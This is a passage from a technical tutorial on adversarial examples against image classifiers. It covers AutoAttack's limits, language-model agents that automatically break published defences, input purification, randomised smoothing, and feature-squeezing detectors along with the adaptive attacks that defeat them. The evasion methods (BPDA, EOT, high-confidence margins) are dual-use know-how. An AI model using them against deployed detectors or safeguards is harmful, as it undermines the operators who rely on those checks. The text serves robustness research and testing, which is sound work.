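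Pintor and colleagues object that this warning depends on finding errors with a black-box attack, which is harder and slower than examining the gradient attack directly. The RobustBench rules also miss some problems. Networks with dummy classes appear to satisfy all three rules, yet AutoAttack greatly overestimated their robust accuracy.

Researchers often treat AutoAttack as the whole test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that they have converged. It then uses AutoAttack to follow that advice. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence, but its attacks are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to a new defence.

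### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how far language models could automate them. Each model ran as an agent that could read files and write and run code. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack them. The agent has to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images within a stated budget, and it succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the clean images.

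The agent works through four tasks that a human attacker would also do. It writes a function that runs the whole defence, makes that function differentiable, tries FGSM and then extends the attack to many steps. In the first version of the paper, the best agent on published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

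Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. The most common failure at the first task was in converting complicated image-processing code into a form the attack could use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Other failures were in the attack itself. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels. The code ran without errors, but the gradient gave no useful direction.

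Clean code made a large difference. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the published ones. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%, compared with 87% of the course defences. Newer models may well do better.

These successes are only partial evidence against Tramèr's conclusion. Carlini, Rando and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that don't use gradients can break many of the defences, so an agent doesn't always have to design a new attack. Some of the defences had published attacks that a model might have been trained on, although giving an agent the attack paper did not improve its results much.

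An agent is already worth trying, since the attacks in the first study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The tester can make the agent's work easier by supplying clean code that runs the complete defence. If the agent produces adversarial images, the tester can check them in seconds by running them through the deployed system. If it finds none, the tester still has to search the agent's code for the same faults as in a human's attack, starting with the gradient.

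## Transforming the input before classification

If the tests show that attacks exploit one kind of image detail, the most direct response is to remove that detail before the image reaches the network. The owner can add such a transformation to a network already in use, often without retraining. It has to destroy the perturbation but leave enough of the image to classify, so each transformation has a setting that trades robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

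### Removing fine detail

The simplest blur is a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of a small neighbourhood. Suppose the filter averages 2 by 2 pixels and the attacker raises and lowers pixels by ε in a checkerboard pattern. Every 2 by 2 window then contains two raised pixels and two lowered ones. The average change is (ε − ε − ε + ε)/4 = 0, so the filter erases the perturbation. If the attacker instead raises every pixel by ε, which uses the same L∞ budget, the average change in every window is ε and the filter leaves the perturbation unchanged.

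An attacker who knows about the filter therefore uses coarse patterns. If the squares of the checkerboard are 8 pixels wide instead of 1, 49 of every 64 windows lie inside a single square and pass on the full ε. Only the windows that straddle a border average to zero. A 4 by 4 filter reduces the 49 to 25, but it also blurs the object more. A mean filter is differentiable, so the attacker can run PGD on the filter and the network together to find changes that pass through the filter.

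A blur is worth trying if the Fourier heat map or the band-limited attack shows that errors come mainly from high frequencies. The tester then has to choose the filter's width. A blur does not protect a network that coarse patterns can also fool, and standard models often made errors on such patterns in the Fourier tests described earlier.

JPEG compression removes fine detail more selectively. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones, and they grow as the quality setting falls. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 23 becomes 2.3, which rounds to 2 and decodes as 20. A perturbation that raises the strength to 24 disappears, because 2.4 also rounds to 2. But if a perturbation raises the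 strength to 25.5, the pattern decodes as 30, so compression turns a change of 2.5 into a change of 10. JPEG is worth trying when the measurements favour a blur, and its quality setting is the one to tune.

### Rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG alongside two methods that rebuild the picture. Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and looks for a smooth image z that agrees with the rest of the original x:

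minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the pixels that the method keeps and 0 for the others, and TV is the total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0.50, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.53 has a total variation of 0.15, and a flat row has a total variation of 0. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 whether it happens in one step or gradually, so the method can flatten small ripples without blurring a sharp edge. The weight λ sets how flat the result is, and Guo and colleagues used 0.03. This method suits a network that is vulnerable to many small changes, especially in areas that should be smooth, such as the background.

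Image quilting replaces every 5 by 5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from clean photographs, and chooses the seams so that the joins don't show. No altered pixel survives, but the attacker still influences the choice of patches. The tester can adjust the patch size, the database and the number of close matches from which the program picks one at random. If the network usually classifies by texture rather than shape in the texture–shape test, quilting is an obvious candidate because it rewrites surface detail. The network must then classify clean images with rewritten surfaces too. A ResNet-50 that Guo and colleagues retrained on quilted images had a clean accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 76% for the ordinary version.

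Other methods use a generative model of natural images. PixelDefend moves the input to a more probable image within a fixed distance, which is the setting to tune. Defense-GAN replaces the input with a close match that an image generator can produce. Both assume that adversarial examples are improbable under such a model. *Obfuscated Gradients* tested this assumption on handwritten digits and found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left unchanged.

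Diffusion purification is the most successful method of this type. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove random noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure, which first adds noise to the input:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Each entry of n is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The noise level, which determines α, needs tuning because too little noise leaves the perturbation intact and too much erases the object.

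For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used a noise level at which α is about 0.9. The noise in each pixel value is then about five times as large as a change of 8/255. This isn't enough to drown the perturbation, because random noise cancels across pixels, whereas a chosen perturbation adds up, as in the 100-pixel score. Along the direction of the perturbation, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but their theorem doesn't establish how close they are at a given level. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the denoising. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often just weaken the perturbation.

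Purification doesn't depend on finding one weak band or norm, so it is a candidate when a network fails under several kinds of attack. In the first tests of DiffPure, robust accuracy was 70.0% against L∞ attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks and 55.0% against attacks that warp the image slightly. A network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. However, later work improved on the attacks used in these tests of DiffPure.

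### Adding randomness

Random resizing and padding changes the position and scale of the image before every classification. In the version that *Obfuscated Gradients* examined, the defence enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which introduced the method, also tried it with only four positions that differed by a single pixel. Adversarial examples built by an iterative attack for one position transferred poorly to the others, while examples from single-step attacks transferred much better.

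Random cropping works in a similar way. Guo and colleagues took 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224 by 224 photograph, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions.

These methods are most promising when the perturbations exploit quirks of one set of weights. The test on retrained copies can show whether they do. In that test by Crawford and colleagues, small random transformations undid most perturbations designed to exploit such quirks but very few ordinary PGD examples. The settings to tune are the range of sizes or positions and the number of runs to average.

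The defender can also add Gaussian noise to the pixels if tests show that the network is weak at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy images did much better at those frequencies than standard ones. The standard deviation of the noise has to suit the network, and a standard model usually needs retraining before it can classify very noisy images.

### Results against weaker and stronger attacks

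Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to be hard to attack because both involve random choices and steps without a useful gradient. In their tests of quilting, they set the L2 length of the perturbation to 0.06 times that of the image. The network retrained on quilted images correctly classified 64% to 66% of the adversarial examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy fell to between 31% and 40% when the attacker had the retrained network's weights but ignored the quilting.

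They did not test an attacker who also knew the transformation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested one in *Obfuscated Gradients*, using EOT for cropping, BPDA for JPEG, and both together for total variation minimisation and quilting. Even with the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% at a ratio of only 0.01.

The table compares earlier and later results for several defences. Some of the earlier attacks ignored the defence, and others accounted for it but were too weak.

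| Defence | Data and budget | Earlier attack | Accuracy | Later attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 ratio 0.01 | Ignored the transformation | over 60% | BPDA and EOT as needed | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | Used a few fixed patterns | 32.8% | EOT | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Did not attack the full system | 46% | BPDA | 9% |
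| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | AutoAttack with an inexact gradient | 70.6% | PGD and EOT with a better gradient | 46.8% |
| GDMP, another diffusion purifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | BPDA | 75.6% | PGD and EOT with a better gradient | 24.1% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | Web pages, L∞ 64/255 | Ignored the defence | 40.0% | Through the defence | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | Web pages, L∞ 64/255 | Ignored the defence | 39.6% | Through the defence | 12.1% |
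| Four-step diffusion purifier | Web pages, L∞ 64/255 | Ignored the defence | 87.5% | Through the defence | 57.5% |

The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack on a larger set of patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT needed only a random sample of patterns at each step to find perturbations that worked for nearly all of them. Accuracy is 0.0% even when an attack counts as successful only if the classifier is wrong in all ten of ten runs.

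DiffPure was harder to test because backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes more memory than most testers have. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving another equation for the gradient. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver. With this method, DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the corresponding figures for ResNet-50 were 40.93% and 37.89%.

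Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead backpropagated through a shortened process that removes the same total noise in fewer denoising steps. They used PGD with 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint gradient and 46.84% when it used the shortened process. AutoAttack with the better gradient still left accuracy at 63.60%. The first result was too high because the gradient was inexact and the attack was poorly suited to a random defence. The test used 512 images, so the margin of error is about 4 points, far less than these differences.

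BPDA, which works well on simpler filters, did even worse, leaving DiffPure at 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to BPDA's usual assumption that a filter's output is close to its input. This holds for mean filters, Gaussian blurs and JPEG, but diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the assumption gives a misleading gradient.

The better attacks also reduce the apparent value of randomness. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when its denoising involved no random choices. They suggested that randomness made the defence harder to attack, but the gap could also have arisen because the attack handled randomness badly. *ADBM* (2024) later attacked DiffPure with the full gradient, 200 steps and 20 gradients per step. Robust accuracy was then 45.83% with random denoising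 and 41.21% without, a gap of less than 5 points. Randomness also lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 90.49%. Nie and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they increased the noise level. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients and found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than first claimed. According to *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification does better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT. Robust accuracy should be measured with the strongest attack available, so a comparison that uses only AutoAttack favours purification. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with EOT is the more effective attack on diffusion purifiers, but still uses AutoAttack with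 full gradients so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training.

The web-page figures come from Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text together, so the results may not carry over to a convolutional network used as a classifier. The model had to pick a requested product from five on a web shop's page. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is eight times the usual limit and enough to be visible.

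The adaptive attack ran for 60 steps through each defence on 60 pages. It lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 16/255. Random guessing would score 20%, so the attack was steering predictions towards wrong answers rather than just making them random. The 95% intervals for JPEG are wide, 28.3% to 51.7% for the 40.0% figure and 1.7% to 16.7% for the 8.3% figure, but they don't overlap.

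Diffusion purification did much better. The purifier in the table adds more noise in the areas that matter most to the model, and it kept 57.5% against the adaptive attack. A version with more noise kept 80.8% but lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy instead of 3.0. Lin and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, because the attack had to compute gradients through the denoising and fresh noise at every step. DiffPure's history is a good reason to take that caution seriously.

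### Randomised smoothing

All the accuracies so far depend on how good the attack was. Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that gives a guarantee against every attack within a calculated L2 distance. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. To classify an image x, make many noisy copies with the same σ, run the network on each and take the label with the most votes.
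3. Make a second, larger set of noisy copies and count the votes for that label. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the network gives the label to a random noisy copy. The bound has a small, chosen chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a share p of the distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32, so no perturbation with an L2 length below 0.32 can change the most probable label. With 1,000 noisy copies, about 930 must receive the same label for the lower bound to reach 0.9.

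The formula can be derived from the case where a flat boundary separates the winning class from the rest and x is a distance d from it. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). If the attacker moves the image a distance r towards the boundary, the probability falls to Φ((d − r)/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than d. Setting p = Φ(d/σ) gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for any network.

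The main drawback is the number of copies the network has to classify. Certifying one image usually takes 100,000 runs of the network, though a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer. The certified radius grows slowly as copies are added. Even if every vote agrees, with σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, 1,000 copies certify a radius of at most 0.62, and 100,000 copies at most 0.95. Increasing σ allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes.

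The guarantee is also weak when converted to the usual L∞ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by the same amount produces a perturbation with an L2 norm about 55 times that amount. An L2 radius of 0.32 therefore covers all L∞ perturbations only up to about 1.5/255. For a photograph 224 pixels square, the limit is about 0.2/255.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71% by putting a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy. The design resembles DiffPure, but the vote gives it a guarantee that holds against any attack within the radius.

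### When preprocessing is still reasonable

Preprocessing can be useful if attackers don't know about it. In the web-page test, the diffusion purifier raised accuracy against such attackers far more than JPEG or noise did, while reducing clean accuracy by a similar amount. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also acknowledge that quilting may be stronger when the attacker lacks complete information about the process.

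Relying on a secret transformation is risky, because an attacker may only need to guess the general type of defence. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 20 on photographs containing text, with changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 66.9% against perturbations designed to survive qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when they added a perturbation designed for qualities from 10 to 95, although the attacker still didn't know the setting in use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that an attacker without access to a commercial model's weights can often test perturbations through its public interface or a private account before using them. A defender who keeps the transformation secret should therefore limit such trials where possible, and still know what accuracy would remain if the secret got out.

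A transformation can also be combined with another defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the second-placed defence in a competition at the NIPS conference added random resizing and padding to an adversarially trained network. The ranking doesn't show how much the resizing and padding contributed. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure and adversarial training together were more robust than either alone, but they measured this with AutoAttack and the inexact gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients* found that PixelDefend did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained network when the attack accounted for PixelDefend. The tester should therefore run an adaptive attack on the combination and compare the result with that for the adversarially trained network alone.

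A useful transformation can still be too slow or damage the images that matter. Total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem for every image, and Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use. Lin and colleagues reduced the time per web page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 seconds by cutting the denoising from 200 steps to four, with little change in accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence. In their tests on photographs containing text, shrinking each picture to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while processing it in overlapping tiles at full size lowered it by 4.0 points.

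## Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing runs the network on both the original image and a transformed copy and compares the two outputs, whereas a preprocessing defence classifies only the transformed image. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that digital images hold far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room for a perturbation. The transformation, called a squeezer, turns many slightly different images into the same one, so a large difference between the outputs suggests that it has undone a perturbation.

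### What each squeezer removes

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For i bits, with values from 0 to 1, the program multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 3 bits the multiplier is 7, so 0.60 becomes 4.2, then 4, then 0.571. If an attacker has raised the value to 0.63, it becomes 4.41, which also rounds to 4 and gives 0.571. Rounding is meant for perturbations that change many pixels slightly, and it can't undo a large change, such as one from 0.1 to 1.

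At 1 bit every value becomes 0 or 1. This suits MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If a value starts below 0.2 or above 0.8, a change of 0.3 can't move it across the cutoff at 0.5.

Median filtering is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels. Xu and colleagues mostly used a window of 2 by 2 pixels and took the larger of the two middle values. If three pixels in the window have values of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 and the attacker raises the fourth to 1, the filter outputs 0.22, which removes the isolated bright pixel. If the attacker raises two of the four to 1, the filter outputs 1, so a pair of bright pixels can survive.

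The third squeezer, non-local means, searches a wide area around each small patch for similar patches and averages them. If the perturbation varies randomly from patch to patch, averaging cancels much of it but preserves edges that recur across the image.

The table shows how well each squeezer worked alone on CIFAR-10 against attacks not designed to evade it. The network was a DenseNet. Each attack produced 100 adversarial examples, so the margins of error reach about 10 points. The Carlini–Wagner attacks targeted the next class in the list.

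| Squeezer | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | Carlini–Wagner L2 | Carlini–Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.6% | 17% | 12% | 40% | 0% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.1% | 21% | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 89.3% | 38% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 27% | 80% | 84% | 11% |

Median filtering worked against the L0 attack, as intended, while rounding failed. The median filter also did best against the other attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. No squeezer did well against FGSM, the simplest attack in the test. Squeezers probably cope better with small perturbations, and the FGSM perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack.

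Xu and colleagues don't recommend a squeezer as a defence on its own, because an attacker can exploit it. Against 1-bit rounding, for example, an attacker could submit a picture whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but rounding could turn the picture into any black-and-white image the attacker likes. Comparing the network's outputs for the original and the rounded copy should expose this trick.

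### The score and its threshold

The detector compares the two softmax outputs by their L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between them:

s = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(squeezed x)|

Here pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k. The score is 0 if the outputs are identical and 2 if the network assigns probability 1 to one class before squeezing and to a different class afterwards. For example, with the classes cat, dog and ship, if the original image gets (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the squeezed copy gets (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), the score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.60. That is above the threshold of 1.1402 that Xu and colleagues set for CIFAR-10, so the system rejects the image.

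The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the system uses several squeezers and keeps the highest score. With three squeezers, the network has to run four times for every image. The defender sets the threshold on clean images alone:

1. Collect clean images like those the system will receive, and divide them into two sets.
2. Run the network on every image in the first set and on each of its squeezed copies.
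3. Compute a score for each squeezer and keep the highest.
4. Choose a threshold that at most 5% of these scores exceed. With 1,000 images, the 51st-highest score will do.
5. Measure the share of images above the threshold in the second set. This is the false-positive rate.

The procedure needs no adversarial examples, so the threshold isn't tuned to particular attacks, but it depends on how well the network classifies squeezed images. When Xu and colleagues used 1-bit rounding alone on CIFAR-10, it changed the network's predictions for so many clean images that the threshold was 1.9997. Almost nothing could exceed that, and the detector caught 1.3% of the successful adversarial examples.

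Choosing the detection threshold that maximizes accuracy can produce many false alarms. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) chose theirs this way in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, using a test set in which half the images were adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 95.3% of the adversarial examples but rejected 20.3% of clean images. They attributed the false alarms to the network, which classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly and gave unstable outputs for many of them.

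### Detection rates and false alarms

With the 5% rule, Xu and colleagues got the following results against attacks that ignored the detector. The detection rate counts only adversarial examples that fooled the network.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.93% |
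| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, 2 by 2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.33% |

The ImageNet detector's false-positive rate exceeded the 5% target on the held-out images. Each half of the data had only about 450 clean images, so chance may explain part of the excess, but a defender should confirm the rate on a larger set.

The detection rates are averages, so they depend on which attacks were tested. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini–Wagner, and the detector caught at least 98% of the successful examples from each. It caught 55.0% from BIM, an iterative form of FGSM, and only 20.8% from FGSM itself, which needs the least computation of the attacks tested.

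The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, the CIFAR-10 detector flags an average of 0.845 attacks and about 493 clean images in every 10,000 images, so only 0.17% of its alarms are real. If one image in ten were an attack, about 66% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

A stricter threshold still leaves most alarms false when attacks are rare. To compare their method with MagNet, a detector that uses a trained image filter, Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%. The detection rate for successful adversarial examples fell to 61.9%, and if one image in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.5% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 84.5%, the detector would have to reject fewer than one clean image in 10,000. A few hundred clean images are far too few to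 establish such a low rate.

Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the system does with them. Asking a user to take another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but sending 493 images to a human reviewer to find one attack may cost more than the attack would. Xu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an online service could also use alarms to identify malicious clients, since the detector flags some failed attacks. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 22% of the failed attacks, but there were fewer than 30 of these, so the figure is very rough.

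### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, raised only κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead in the Carlini–Wagner attack. They kept the networks, squeezers and thresholds that Xu and colleagues had used, and still did not adapt the attack to the detector.

At κ = 10, the value in the original tests, 32% of the untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled the network without setting off the detector. This rose to 78% at κ = 30, 96% at κ = 50 and 100% at κ = 70. Across these four settings, the average L2 length of the perturbations rose from 0.27 to 0.71, 1.42 and 2.83. BIM also reached 100%, with an average L∞ change of 0.070 (about 18/255). Neither kind of targeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at κ = 10, which is consistent with the high detection rates that Xu and colleagues reported for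 them, but at κ = 50 they succeeded 94% to 98% of the time.

When the network is more confident in the wrong class, it tends to keep the same wrong answer after squeezing, so the score stays low. The original tests used attacks that were good at finding small perturbations, which is the wrong choice for testing a squeezer. A tester should let the attack use the whole perturbation budget, even in a static test.

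How damaging the result is depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. Sharma and Chen consider the altered CIFAR-10 pictures visually close to the originals, but a change of 18/255 is more than twice the customary limit. On MNIST, BIM reached 100% only with an average L∞ change of 0.90, and they acknowledge that the distortion was obvious. EAD, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 length of the change, did better on MNIST. It got 95% of untargeted examples past the detector at κ = 30, with an average L2 length of 3.26.

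### Attacks designed for the squeezers

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already attacked the squeezers directly. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on the network without the rounding. After every step, they rounded the image and checked whether the network misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful perturbation. For the median filter, they included the filter in the network under attack.

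They started with 100 test images from each dataset and attacked those that the network classified correctly. Every attack on the defended systems in the table succeeded on every image, so the comparison is between the average L2 lengths of the perturbations.

| System under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
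| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits made the attacker use a perturbation more than four times as long. Even so, its length of 0.945 is equivalent to changing all 3,072 values by only about 4/255. The median filter added nothing on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a larger, 5-by-5 filter made the attack easier, and the average perturbation length fell to 0.612.

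To beat the detector, the attack followed the gradients for the original image and its median-filtered copy together. It accepted an image only if the network misclassified it and the outputs for the image, its median-filtered copy and its rounded copy were all within 0.3076 of each other in L1 distance. This threshold was the best for MNIST in an early version of the defence, and it was much stricter than the 1.1402 later set for CIFAR-10. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so they looked more normal by this measure.

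Fooling the combined detector took less distortion than fooling rounding alone, 0.601 against 0.945, which is odd. A detector score under 0.3076 means that rounding reduces the wrong class's lead by at most that amount. If the lead is larger, the image also fools the network after rounding, so it would have counted as a smaller successful perturbation in the test of rounding alone. The search against rounding alone therefore probably missed many smaller perturbations, and 0.945 overstates the protection.

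### Why rounding gives so little protection

Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), with seven boundaries halfway between them. At ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, the attacker can push a value across a boundary if it lies within 0.0314 on either side. These zones cover 7 × 2 × 0.0314 = 0.44 of the range. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 44% of them can cross a boundary, and rounding then changes each of these by 1/7, or 0.143, which is more than four times the attacker's maximum change.

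Only half of the 44% can cross in the direction the attacker needs, so the average useful change is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031. This is the same as without rounding, as it was for the 100-pixel score.

Rounding to more bits lets an attacker push more values across a rounding boundary, though each jump is smaller. At the same ε, about 94% of values can cross a boundary with 4 bits, and all of them can with 5 bits, the setting in the CIFAR-10 detector. The L∞ attacks in the original CIFAR-10 tests changed values by only about 2/255 to 4/255, so they could push fewer values across a boundary. Rounding suits MNIST better because so few of its pixel values are near the single cutoff.

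### The designers' reply

Xu and colleagues ran He's attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a better network and a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images. Attacks aimed at the next class succeeded on 44%, and those aimed at the least likely class succeeded on 24%.

The threshold explains much of the difference between these rates and He's 100%. If the network gives the same wrong class a probability of at least p for the unsqueezed image and every squeezed copy, the score can't exceed 2(1 − p). To stay under the CIFAR-10 threshold, the attacker needs a p of only 0.43, as long as the wrong class is also the top prediction for the unsqueezed image. On MNIST, p has to be about 0.9986.

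Xu and colleagues also objected that He's attack could change pixels without limit, and that many of the successful digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When they clipped the perturbations to the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for the others. The objection to unlimited changes is fair, but clipping is a poor test. The attack minimised L2 length rather than the largest change to any pixel, and its untargeted successes had an average L∞ change of 0.79. Clipping such a perturbation afterwards will usually stop it from working. An attack that kept within 0.3 from the start might have found other perturbations that succeeded.

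As a countermeasure, they proposed making the squeezers random. They drew the cutoff for 1-bit rounding from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. Without a limit on pixel changes, the three success rates fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17.0%, 16.2% and 7.6%. They then made an obvious improvement to the attack by targeting cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The rates rose to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%, though the perturbations were larger. Using three fixed cutoffs only crudely approximates the averaging in EOT, which would sample many cutoffs.

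Xu, Evans and Qi tested adaptive attacks only on MNIST, because they had no version of non-local means for the software that ran the attack. The paper therefore has no adaptive test of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors. A tester could now use BPDA to approximate gradients through the rounding and through non-local means, whose output resembles its input. The attack would sum the losses for the original image and all its squeezed copies, using the same wrong class as the target for each, and stop when the detection score falls below the threshold.

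Xu and colleagues claim only that squeezing makes the attacker's task considerably harder. In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, they wrote that none of the four best defences in the NIPS competition was robust against an adaptive attacker. One of those defences combined a 2 by 2 median filter with several networks.

### Whether detecting is easier than classifying

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt that detecting them is easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

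He calls a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image with the correct label and, for every perturbation up to ε, either rejects the image or labels it correctly. From any such detector he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search for an image within ε/2 of the input that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

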